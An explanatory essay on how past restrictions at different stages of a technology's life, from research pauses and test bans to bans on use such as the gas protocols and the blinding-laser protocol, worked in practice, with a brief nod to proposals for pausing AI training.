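# Restricting a technology at different stages: what past bans on development, testing, sale and use achieved

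## At which stages can a technology be restricted, and what counts as success?

Governments, and occasionally scientists themselves, restrict technologies they judge dangerous, but a restriction rarely covers everything people do with a technology. In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague outlawed firing gas shells in war but not making them. American drug companies may look for any medicine they like, but they may not sell a new one until a regulator approves it. In 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain genetic experiments. These restrictions applied at different stages between the first laboratory work and everyday use. The stage affects whom a restriction binds, what outsiders can check and which work continues. The same choice arises in proposals to halt the training of AI systems, or only their release.

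### From laboratory to use

A technology's life has roughly seven stages: research, development, testing, production, sale, deployment and use. A rule's restricted stage is the stage it applies to.

A new drug goes through all seven stages. Research starts in a laboratory, where chemists look for a compound that acts on a disease. In development, they turn the compound into something a person could take and try it on cells and animals to answer what *The Drug Development Process*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), calls "basic questions about safety". Testing on people comes next. The company files an application with the FDA, and the Code of Federal Regulations, in *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), lets trials begin thirty days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency orders a hold. The company can sell the drug only after FDA reviewers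 go through all the data and approve it. Production then grows to market scale, pharmacies and hospitals stock the drug (its deployment), and patients use it. The FDA keeps monitoring the drug because, as Biotility's *Drug Development Overview* points out, nobody can have complete information about a drug's safety when it is approved.

The stages don't always follow a strict order. A drug company has to make batches for its trials long before it makes any for the market. For a drug, sale and deployment happen at almost the same time, but an army can buy a missile and store it for years before any unit deploys it.

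### Bans, limits, gates and pauses

Rules differ in form as well as in the stage they apply to. A ban forbids an activity outright. A use ban forbids using a technology but not making or owning it, while a full-chain ban covers development, production, stockpiling and use. A quantity limit allows an activity up to a set amount. An approval gate forbids a step until an authority has reviewed the evidence and consented. A moratorium suspends an activity for a set time or until a condition is met, and may be voluntary.

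One agreement can mix these forms. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, allowed each country two sites with 100 missile interceptors apiece, a quantity limit that a 1974 protocol halved. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, the treaty also banned outright the development, testing or deployment of missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers.

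A ban and a moratorium can differ by only a few words. Chest of Books' *Declarations Of The Peace Conference At The Hague* reprints two examples from 1899. The powers agreed not to drop explosives from balloons "for a period of five years", but their promise not to use gas projectiles had no end date.

A regulator's inaction can allow a technology to proceed at one stage and block it at another. If the FDA does not respond within thirty days to a request to test a drug on people, the trials may begin, but the drug cannot be marketed until the FDA approves it. The two stages are also legally separate. Under *21 CFR 312*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, a drug in authorised trials is exempt from the rule that drugs must be approved before sale, so the company may ship it to the investigators.

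### Where arms control has acted

Arms control offers the longest list of cases. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, identify four points in a weapon's life cycle at which states have intervened: access, production, quantity and use. Nonproliferation agreements, such as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), aim to keep states from getting the underlying technology. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions leave the technology open to everyone but forbid developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons. Arms-limitation treaties permit production but cap the number of weapons. Other agreements regulate or forbid the use of a weapon in war.

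Beyond the stages in the figure, Scharre and Lamberth's summary table of more than forty historical attempts includes restrictions on testing (the nuclear test treaties) and on deployment (no weapons in Antarctica, no nuclear weapons on the seabed). All seven entries from the turn of the twentieth century ban use alone, while the four that run from development through to use date from 1972 or later. None of the entries restricts research, although their definition of arms control includes such restrictions. Examples of restrictions on research come from biology, where scientists and funders imposed them.

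The table below lists the main weapons and civilian regimes by the year states, regulators or scientists adopted them. Its weapons entries mostly follow Scharre and Lamberth's classification, which includes use among the activities that the Biological Weapons Convention bans. Article I of the convention does not mention use, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) notes that the treaty's members declared in 1996 that they regard use as a violation.

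| Regime | Year | Restricted stage | What stayed legal | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration on asphyxiating gases | 1899 | Use of gas projectiles | Making and owning them; releasing gas by other means | Yes, in wars between parties |
| Geneva Protocol on gas and bacteriological warfare | 1925 | Use in war | Development, production, stockpiling | Yes |
| US drug approval | 1938, tightened 1962 | Sale; later also trials on people | Laboratory and animal work | Yes |
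| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Underground explosions, if no debris crossed a border | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Development, production, stockpiling; use by implication | Research; agents with a protective or other peaceful purpose | Yes |
| US rule on civil supersonic flight over land | 1973 | Use | Building the aircraft; supersonic flight over the sea | Yes |
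| Pause on recombinant DNA work | 1974 | Research (certain experiments) | Other recombinant DNA experiments | No |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals | 1987 | Production and trade | Running equipment that already contained the chemicals | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | Development, production, stockpiling, use | Peaceful chemistry; riot-control agents for policing | Yes |
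| Protocol on blinding laser weapons | 1995 | Use, and transfer to others | Development; lasers that dazzle temporarily | Yes |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1996 | Testing in every environment | Weapons work without a nuclear explosion | Drafted as binding; not in force |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 1997 | Development, production, stockpiling, use | Anti-vehicle mines | Yes |
| Pause on bird-flu transmissibility experiments | 2012 | Research | Other influenza research | No |
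| US funding pause on gain-of-function research | 2014 | Research (new federal grants) | Work without federal money | Only as a condition of funding |

### Why the boundaries are in dispute

A column headed "restricted stage" can make the boundaries between stages look clearer than they often are. They are fairly clear for drugs, because the law ties each one to an event, such as the receipt of an application. Treaties seldom tie them to such definite events.

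The Biological Weapons Convention forbids development for hostile purposes but not research, and no internationally accepted definition separates the two. Britain's draft of July 1969 would have bound states not to conduct or permit research aimed at producing the forbidden agents. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* recounts how American and Soviet diplomats left the word "research" out of the final text. The treaty also permits protective work, which makes the line harder to draw, because a laboratory that wants to test a mask or a detector may need a small amount of the agent itself. American policy from November 1969 confined the national programme to defence, yet it expressly allowed research into "offensive aspects" where defence required it. The paper also describes its author's attempt in 1970 to tell offensive work from defensive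 work. The attempt found that this was perhaps possible, but that an observer's verdict depended largely on what he or she already knew or suspected about the country's programme as a whole, which the paper admits is circular.

The ABM Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted missile defences but did not define research. According to the Arms Control Association, both countries understood the ban on development to start when a component left the laboratory for field testing, because neither could verify what the other did inside its laboratories.

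In 1985 the Soviet Union tried to move that line back. It proposed restricting "scientific research" as well as testing and deployment under the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the Reagan administration's programme for shooting down missiles, partly from space. The CIA's *Soviet Proposals to Restrict SDI Activities* (1986) describes how Soviet negotiators then gave inconsistent accounts of which research they meant. They distinguished exploratory work from "purposeful" work under military contract, but these Soviet categories did not fit American engineering. Soviet design bureaus built a mockup only after officials had approved a weapon for full-scale development, whereas American engineers often built and tested mockups before anyone had settled on a design. The same rule against mockups would therefore have stopped the Americans at an earlier stage than the Soviets.

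By spring 1986 the Soviet side had dropped "scientific research" from its proposal and presented this as a concession. The CIA judged that the proposal covered the same activities as before, because the new definition of development still began with the construction of mockups, inside laboratories as well as outside.

In October 1985, meanwhile, senior US officials adopted a looser reading of the ABM Treaty, under which it banned only the deployment of SDI weapons, not their development or testing. *SDI and the ABM Treaty* (Irish, 1986) shows that the argument depended on the treaty's definition of a missile-defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars, rather than on the word "develop". If that phrase limited the treaty to the technology of 1972, its ban on development did not cover lasers in orbit. Irish thought that an unbiased reading of the main text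 would probably favour the stricter view. President Reagan endorsed the looser reading as legally correct but said that his administration would keep to the stricter one. An assistant secretary of defense promptly described this policy as temporary.

Tests bring a different problem because the same event can be an experiment that teaches engineers something or a demonstration that shows others what a government has. The drafters of the 1963 test ban dealt with this by forbidding "any other nuclear explosion" along with weapon tests. In a report quoted in Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, Acting Secretary of State George Ball explained to President Kennedy that this phrase covered peaceful explosions, which were too hard to tell from weapon tests without additional controls.

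The 1963 treaty left underground explosions legal if their debris stayed within the testing country's borders. On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device more than a hundred metres below the desert. Schneider (1974), in *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*, reported that India's foreign secretary had called it a peaceful experiment, useful for mining and earth moving. The American chargé d'affaires replied that the United States did not believe peaceful explosions could be distinguished from military ones. India had also not signed the NPT, so the peaceful label mattered more for diplomacy than for law. Raja Ramanna, the physicist who had led the work, later conceded that the device "was a bomb" (quoted by the Nuclear Museum).

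### Four tests of success

Scharre and Lamberth count arms control as successful when it restrains how states develop, produce, deploy or use weapons, and they include partial and temporary successes. This is a reasonable way to sort forty-odd cases, but it gives the same label to findings that should be kept separate. Much of the disagreement about whether a ban "worked" comes from people applying different tests to the same facts.

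Compliance, the narrowest test, is whether the parties bound by a rule did what it required at the restricted stage. The text in the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* shows that the 1899 gas declaration applied only in a war between its signatories and lapsed as soon as a non-signatory joined in, so firing a gas shell after that point was not a breach. Compliance can also be excellent because the states that matter never signed. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar whose work Scharre and Lamberth build on, argues that a treaty could hardly be called successful if the weapon's producers and users had stayed out of it.

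A restriction can also be judged by whether it slowed or stopped work on the technology itself, whichever stage it targeted. This is separate from compliance. A state that moved all its nuclear tests underground after 1963 complied fully with the Limited Test Ban Treaty but could use those tests to keep developing new warheads. Conversely, a government that breaks a rule in secret may have to manage with fewer people and fewer tests, which may slow its work. The effect on development is harder to judge than compliance because it requires estimating how fast the work would have gone without the rule.

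How long a restriction lasted should be judged against how long it was meant to last. Scharre and Lamberth class the Hague restriction on balloon-dropped explosives as short-lived, but the 1899 declaration had a term of only five years. The ABM Treaty had no end date and lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. How much such a withdrawal matters depends partly on breakout time, which is how long a party that abandons a restriction needs to regain the forbidden capability. If that takes a few weeks, even a long period of compliance has little lasting effect.

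The last measure of success is whether the harm that prompted the rule fell. Some rules had more than one purpose. Scharre and Lamberth write that the nuclear test treaties were meant both to reduce the effects on civilians and to limit arms races. Moving tests underground greatly reduces the harm to people downwind but need not slow the arms race, so the 1963 treaty could succeed at one purpose and fail at the other. Harm may also fall for reasons unrelated to the rule, for instance because armies lost interest in a weapon that had never been much use to them.

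## What happens when only the use of a weapon is banned?

A ban on use restricts governments less than almost any other limit on weapons, because they can keep the weapon. Three such bans had very different results. Armies broke the 1899 ban on gas shells within months of going to war. The main European powers kept to the 1925 ban on gas when they fought each other from 1939 to 1945. No army is known to have fielded the blinding lasers that states outlawed in 1995.

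### The 1899 declaration and the cylinders at Ypres

The gas declaration's one substantive sentence, as published by the ICRC, committed the powers to give up "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". This covered gas only if a projectile carried it, and only if the projectile had no other purpose, so a shell that also scattered shrapnel arguably fell outside the ban. Britain waited eight years to join, and its accession note, published by its foreign ministry, the FCDO (1907), is dated 30 August 1907. By 1914 Britain, France and Germany were all parties.

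Armies tried gas almost as soon as the First World War began. As Scharre and Lamberth recount, French troops threw tear-gas grenades in August 1914, to no effect. Germany fired 3,000 irritant shells at British troops in October and 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians the following January, but the gas in the January attack liquefied in the cold. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 cylinders by hand and let the breeze carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 French troops and many of the Germans releasing it.

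The French and British governments protested that the attack broke international law. Germany answered that the declaration covered only gas delivered by projectile, and the wording supported this. Scharre and Lamberth think the attack clearly violated the spirit of the declaration. They add that Germany had already fired gas shells twice, which undermines its claim to have complied with the wording.

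A broader declaration would have taken away Germany's excuse, but it would probably not have kept gas out of the war. Britain copied the cylinder method at Loos a few months later, and the wind blew the chlorine back over British troops. Both sides then switched to gas-filled artillery and mortar shells, even though the declaration forbade them. By the end of the war, the warring countries had developed 21 toxic agents and fired 66 million gas shells. Commanders were desperate to break the stalemate and did not yet know how little gas would achieve. Germany also feared that France would use gas first, and false American newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have added to that fear. Gas killed an estimated 90,000 people, less than one percent of the war's dead.

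### The Geneva Protocol as a promise not to strike first

After the First World War, governments considered restricting gas before it reached the battlefield. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) explains why they returned to banning its use. In 1920 Britain asked a commission of military officers at the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, about earlier restrictions. The officers replied that limits on peacetime production would not stop wartime use, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. The following year Lord Robert Cecil, one of the League's architects, suggested asking scientists to publish all their research on war gases. He argued that using the weapons would become impracticable if every country had the same knowledge.

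In May 1925 the United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gas to a conference on the arms trade in Geneva. Delegates objected that countries without a chemical industry would be at a disadvantage against countries that had one. The delegates also had no good way to tell a war gas from an industrial chemical. Most concluded that a trade ban was of little value unless states first gave up using gas, so they wrote a separate protocol of barely one page. It forbids the use in war of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", and does not mention projectiles. At Poland's urging, it also covers bacteriological warfare.

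The Protocol restricts only use, and it binds its parties only "as between themselves", which Zanders reads as a contract. If one side uses gas, the other may reply with gas, and the promise does not protect non-parties, colonies or insurgents. Many governments spelled this out in reservations when they ratified. The Protocol therefore became a promise not to use gas first, which gave each party a reason to own the weapon, because the threat of retaliation enforces the promise.

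Work on new chemical weapons continued after the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned only their use. In 1936 the German chemist Gerhard Schrader discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, while looking for insecticides, and sarin followed in 1938. Both kill in far smaller doses than the gases of the First World War. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas in their Second World War stockpiles, according to Scharre and Lamberth. The Versailles Treaty of 1919 had forbidden Germany to make or possess chemical weapons, but Hitler renounced its military clauses in 1935.

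Italy broke the Protocol when it used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, since both countries were parties. Japan used gas in China but was not yet bound by the Protocol. According to *Geneva Protocol, 17 June 1925*, an introduction to the treaty text, Japan and the United States were the major powers that had not ratified it before the Second World War. Iraq was bound when it used gas extensively in its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988. Scharre and Lamberth write that both sides used chemical weapons in that war, but the evidence against Iran is much weaker. Ethiopia and China had no gas to retaliate with, and neither did Iran when the attacks began.

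The Protocol remains in force and had 146 parties on 1 April 2025. Most governments that made reservations have withdrawn them, because the later conventions on biological and chemical weapons apply whatever an enemy does. The United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975, according to ProCon's *Geneva Protocol 1925*.

### Why the European powers held back

The main European powers did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, apart from a few isolated incidents in Poland that may have been accidental or unauthorised. The usual explanations are fear of retaliation, military unreadiness and a moral taboo.

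Fear of retaliation is the explanation that best fits when gas was and wasn't used. Scharre and Lamberth observe that Germany never used gas against a power that could retaliate with it. British plans also suggest that the legal promise did not hold governments back. If Germany invaded, Britain intended to gas enemy-occupied ports, where dockworkers would lack protection, even though it had given up first use when it ratified the Protocol. But fear of retaliation cannot be the whole explanation, because Britain and Germany also feared air raids on their cities, and their restraint in bombing cities still broke down within a year.

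One possible explanation for why Germany did not use gas in battle during the Second World War is that its army was not ready. Besides a stockpile, gas warfare requires trained units, means of delivery and protection for an army's own troops. The German army still relied heavily on horses, and in its fast campaigns of 1939 to 1941 it had little reason to contaminate ground that its own soldiers would soon cross. Unreadiness explains the early years better than 1944, when Germany had large stocks and was losing.

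Scharre and Lamberth put more weight on what commanders had learned between 1915 and 1939, which was that gas would add suffering without changing the result on the battlefield. But commanders had learned this from chlorine, phosgene and mustard gas, and only Germany had the new nerve agents. German officials seem to have wrongly assumed that the Allies had them too, which again suggests that fear of retaliation deterred Germany from using them.

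In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argued that a taboo restrained the use of gas. Soldiers have called many new weapons barbaric and then grown used to them, so he thought neither horror nor limited usefulness explained why gas remained an exception. He traced the difference partly to The Hague, where states had marked gas as illegitimate before anyone used it on a modern battlefield. On his account, the stigma then made officers and politicians reluctant to prepare for gas warfare, so their unreadiness was partly a result of the taboo. The argument is weakest for Germany, because a government that murdered people in gas chambers during the Holocaust cannot have been restrained by revulsion at gas on the battlefield.

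Fear of retaliation therefore seems to explain Germany's restraint better. The taboo helps explain why the two sides drew the line at any use of gas. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Scharre and Lamberth quote, pointed out that "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and under what circumstances, while "no gas" is unambiguous. Even enemies who could not negotiate could settle on that rule. Scharre and Lamberth call the 1925 treaty a helpful focal point, but not the decisive factor.

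### Blinding lasers

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, but a suitable beam aimed at a person's eyes can also blind permanently. Sweden and Switzerland tried in 1986 to have the use of lasers against people declared illegal. But most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996), in which Doswald-Beck draws on her work at the ICRC. They changed their minds in 1995 because of two products. Norinco, a Chinese arms company, advertised in a leaflet that its "Portable Laser Disturber" could injure an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a rifle-mounted device that was meant to disrupt optical sights but could also blind people up to a kilometre away.

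A January 1995 draft would have made it illegal to "[produce and] employ" blinding lasers, where the brackets marked words still in dispute. A conference in Vienna adopted the final protocol on 13 October 1995 without the ban on production. As printed in Legal Tools' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), it forbids the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. The 1899 declaration, by contrast, did not cover gas shells that had a second purpose.

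The definition also protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary corrective lenses, so it does not cover a soldier looking through binoculars or a gunsight. Armies must take feasible precautions against blinding people with their other lasers, but incidental blinding is not a breach, and neither is developing a blinding laser.

The United States had opposed any such protocol. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* quotes the US delegate arguing in January 1995 that the difficulties for legitimate lasers would outweigh any humanitarian benefit. In May the campaign group Human Rights Watch (1995) published details of ten American programmes for tactical lasers, all apparently able to blind people. Fifty-one members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary, William Perry, at the end of July, and on 1 September he prohibited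 the use of lasers designed to blind permanently.

LCMS is the clearest case of a programme that ended around the ban. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the Army had awarded a $12 million contract for twenty units two months before the cancellation. The Pentagon had spent $23 million and planned to spend $17 million more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*. The Dazer, another laser gun, is a less clear case. The Roanoke Times reported that, according to a Special Operations Command spokesman, the decision not to issue it came before Perry's announcement and was not a direct result of it. Human Rights Watch cites some estimates that the United States had spent more than $400 million on such weapons without fully fielding one. The United States sent two types to the Gulf War but used neither.

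Officials disagreed about why LCMS ended. The Pentagon's spokesman said that it had little real value and that its backpack was so heavy that a soldier could carry nothing else. In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare*, John Gresham, an Army project manager, blamed the public stigma of laser weapons. His account fits the timing better, since the backpack had presumably been just as heavy when the Army signed the contract. The legal texts did not clearly require the cancellation. After Perry's announcement the Army said its plans for LCMS were unaffected, and the protocol still allows lasers aimed at optical instruments. The campaign and the negotiations seem to have made the weapon a political liability before any treaty was in force.

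Scharre and Lamberth stress another reason for the ban's success. Armies may still use dazzlers, lasers that overwhelm a person's sight without lasting damage, so they gave up little by renouncing permanent blinding. This explains continued compliance better than it explains a cancellation in October 1995. Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs Blinding Laser Weapon Ban Becomes International Law* (1998) reported that the Pentagon had cancelled several blinding-laser programmes but appeared to be modifying other weapons, including the Saber 203 and a version of LCMS, for deployment as dazzlers. Part of the development work thus continued under a permitted purpose. Breakout time is probably short, because a dazzler and a blinding laser differ mainly in how much energy reaches the eye.

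### Rules that permitted some uses

The rules on submarines and bombers banned their use only against certain targets. Under the law of naval war, a warship could sink a merchant vessel only after warning it and providing for the crew's safety. A submarine that surfaced to give the warning lost its main protection, and it had no room for the merchant crew.

At first, in 1914, Germany kept to the rule against sinking merchant ships without warning. Britain was arming its merchant ships and had told their captains they could treat any approaching submarine as hostile. It also blockaded Germany, which responded in February 1915 by declaring a war zone around the British Isles. In May a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than a thousand people. After American protests Germany partly limited its submarine attacks, but in January 1917 it abandoned all limits.

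Treaties of 1930 and 1936 restated the old rule, and Hitler ordered his submarines to obey it on the day Britain declared war in 1939. But merchant ships now had radios and could report a submarine's position to British warships. Within weeks Germany was allowing attacks without warning on several classes of ship. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

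The rules on bombing failed in a similar way. A Hague rule of 1907 protected "undefended" towns. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Roosevelt's appeal to spare civilians, and Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the city was defended. Hitler was more careful with Britain, which could hit back, and reserved any decision on terror attacks there for himself.

Britain and Germany abandoned restraint gradually. After German bombers killed about a thousand civilians in Rotterdam, Britain began attacking oil, rail and industrial targets in Germany, but its bombers were so inaccurate that they hit the surrounding towns. On 24 August 1940, several German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Germany began the Blitz, and each side believed it was retaliating.

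Scharre and Lamberth attribute the contrast with gas to the form of the rules. Any use of gas was a clear violation, and leaders could keep the stocks under central control. Bomber crews and submarine captains had to apply a complicated rule in the dark or under fire, and one mistake could look like a decision to escalate. The argument is persuasive for bombing but less so for submarines, which offered a far greater military advantage than gas because they could cut off an enemy's supplies. Scharre and Lamberth think that a total ban on submarines might have held. Russia proposed one in 1899 and Britain did so at the Washington conference of 1921–22, but other states refused both times, so it was never tried.

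### Do use bans hold only for weapons of little value?

A sceptic can argue that armies gave up gas because it was a poor weapon, and blinding lasers because dazzlers were an adequate substitute, and much of the evidence supports this. Scharre and Lamberth accept that many successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective, and they rank military value as the most important influence on whether states want a ban.

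The weapons' low military value only partly explains why these bans held. Gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which restrict sight, breathing and aim, and Iraq found it useful enough to use on a large scale. It could have been devastating against city populations without military protective gear, and the Italian air-power theorist Giulio Douhet had recommended using it that way. Yet Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities for years without using gas. Expanding bullets, which states outlawed in war in 1899, stop a person more reliably than ordinary ones, which is why police forces prefer them, but armies have mostly kept to the ban.

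The bombing of cities suggests that restraint can collapse even when a weapon achieves less than its users hope. The British and German governments had both wanted to avoid such bombing, yet both resorted to it, and it did not break civilian morale in either country. A weapon's value to one side also depends on how the enemy can retaliate and on whether permitted weapons do a similar job. Gas gave neither side much advantage once both had it, and an army with dazzlers and rifles has little need to blind enemy soldiers permanently.

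None of these bans has been tested in the hardest case, where one side has a weapon that it believes will win the war and that the other side cannot answer. Germany's nerve agents came closest, but its leaders do not seem to have known that no other country had them.

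## Did banning nuclear tests stop the development of nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons are tested late in their development, after design and before production in quantity. A test ban therefore applies earlier than a ban on use, and other countries can often detect a test from thousands of kilometres away. Since 1958 governments have agreed on a voluntary pause, a treaty that allowed only underground tests, a cap on the size of those tests and finally a ban on all tests. The nuclear powers mostly kept to these agreements, but none of those made before 1996 stopped them from developing new warheads.

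### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents (Burr and Montford, 2003). The largest American test, Bravo in 1954, was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and radiation contributed to one crew member's death. Public alarm made a halt to testing attractive to both superpowers. The Soviet Union announced one in March 1958, and in August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three hurried through a last round of tests that autumn and had stopped by early November.

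The moratorium suspended only test explosions. Designers kept working, and factories kept building warheads. The American stockpile grew from about 7,300 warheads in 1958 to about 22,200 in 1961, according to figures the Pentagon later declassified. From 1960, the Los Alamos weapons laboratory also ran a few dozen secret experiments in which bomb components produced a brief chain reaction, releasing less energy than a pound of explosive. Their main purpose was to check that a warhead would not go off in an accident.

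The halt in testing did harm some weapons work. The warhead for Polaris, the first American ballistic missile launched from submarines, entered service in 1960 with a mechanical safety device that engineers could not prove in a full test. They later found that the device could fail in a way that would have left many of the warheads duds.

Neither side had made a lasting promise. Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had never joined the pause, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Pentagon and the Soviet military both pressed for new tests. On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ended the moratorium with the first of 59 explosions in about nine weeks. One of them, on 30 October, yielded about fifty megatons, more than three times as much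 as Bravo, and remains the largest nuclear explosion in history. President Kennedy resumed underground tests in mid-September and atmospheric ones the following spring.

The official lists give these yearly totals for the two countries' own tests, in all environments:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 18 | 6 |
| 1956 | 18 | 9 |
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
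| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 |
| 1965 | 38 | 14 |
| 1966 | 48 | 18 |

The superpowers more than made up for the number of tests they missed during the moratorium. Together they averaged 61 tests a year from 1959 to 1962, up from about 52 a year from 1955 to 1958, even though they held none in two of the later years. The Soviet average doubled, while the American average fell by about a quarter. A series of 59 tests takes long preparation, so Soviet designers must have had many devices ready or nearly ready. Waiting almost three years for results must have set both sides back somewhat, since each test guides the next design, but the moratorium seems to have delayed most of the work rather than prevented it.

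### Why the 1963 treaty allowed tests underground

A nuclear explosion in the open air throws up radioactive debris that aircraft and ground stations can collect far away. One deep underground normally leaves its debris in the rock, and its seismic waves can look like those of a small earthquake. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out which tests outsiders could detect. They concluded that 170 control posts in and around Eurasia and North America would pick up atmospheric tests down to one kiloton, the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. They left unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide whether to send inspectors to a suspicious site.

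Diplomats argued over these two questions for more than four years. New American data, which later turned out to be wrong, suggested that the Geneva experts had badly understated how hard it was to tell an underground test from an earthquake. This led the United States to insist more firmly on inspections. US officials at first wanted twenty a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. They later lowered the number to between eight and ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviet Union usually offered three, refused all inspections in late 1961, and a year later hinted that it might again accept two or three.

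Although the gap between three inspections and five was small, both governments were concerned with more than telling earthquakes from nuclear tests. Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to open Soviet society to outsiders. Khrushchev feared that openness, and wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that his country was "in a relatively weak position".

Better seismology might not have been enough, because some American officials wanted to keep testing even if the other side verifiably stopped. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, argued that only an energetic programme "in all environments" could keep America ahead. But Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, thought the United States ran a greater risk without a treaty than with one.

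In the spring of 1960, the negotiators nearly agreed on a compromise that would have banned every test except small underground ones, which a further moratorium would have covered. Then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit that might have settled the details failed. The United States also proposed several times to ban all tests except those underground. Khrushchev rejected this until the late spring of 1963, when relations improved after the fright of the Cuban missile crisis and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy.

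On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, also known as the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Kennedy needed the support of the Joint Chiefs to get the treaty through the Senate, and one of their conditions concerned continued testing. The treaty's passage therefore depended partly on assurances that weapons work would go on underground.

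### Cleaner air and more warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union each conducted more than two-thirds of their nuclear tests after the treaty. National Security Archive (2013) counts 331 American and 221 Soviet tests before it. By the time the two countries stopped testing in the early 1990s, they had conducted 1,030 and 715. National Security Archive (2013) calls all the pre-treaty tests atmospheric, but the American figure must include underground explosions, because the usual count of American tests above ground and under water is about 215.

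Underground tests were enough to develop a new generation of weapons. By the mid-1970s both superpowers had missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a separate target, which required warheads with more power for their weight. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers to develop weapons because it made underground tests routine. Their argument is more convincing about politics than about engineering, because although underground tests cost more, the public worried about them less once the fallout had gone.

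Engineers did lose the ability to test equipment by exposing it to a nuclear explosion in the open air or in space. In Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* (2026), Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, argues that nobody now knows how well modern electronics would survive the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon. He says the models date from a time when transistors were thousands of times larger. Luckey blames the end of all testing in the early 1990s, but the open-air tests on civilian equipment had ended by 1963, and after that engineers had to expose hardware to radiation in tunnels. Exploding a weapon in space to study its pulse would break the 1963 treaty, which the United States has ratified.

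The treaty was a clear success for public health. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from fallout peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and had dropped to about 0.005 by the end of the century. The doses were small, but whole populations received them. A US government study completed in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

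France and China refused to sign the treaty. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, and between them they set off more than sixty atmospheric explosions after the treaty. Both were developing thermonuclear weapons, which use a fission bomb to set off a much larger fusion explosion, and the CIA had judged in 1957 that a country could not develop these without tests. The United States had renounced atmospheric tests but still learned from the French ones. In 1972 the State Department objected that a secret Pentagon programme to collect data on the French tests amounted to taking part in them, which the treaty also forbids. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, let the programme go ahead.

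Even parties to the treaty sometimes spread fallout beyond their borders, because underground explosions could vent radioactive gas or dust through cracks in the ground. The treaty's rule against spreading "radioactive debris" across borders was vague, because the negotiators had never discussed what the phrase meant. The Soviet Union took it to mean only particles, while the United States counted gases too. When American monitors collected debris in the Far East from a Soviet test of January 1965, the Soviet ambassador essentially denied that any could have crossed the border.

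The worst American leak came from the Baneberry test in Nevada in December 1970. Its cloud rose 8,000 feet, and Canada detected radioactive particles from it. The United States suspended its underground tests for six months and put much more effort into containing them. The Soviet Union, which had less to fear from public opinion, did not make a comparable effort, and its tests kept leaking.

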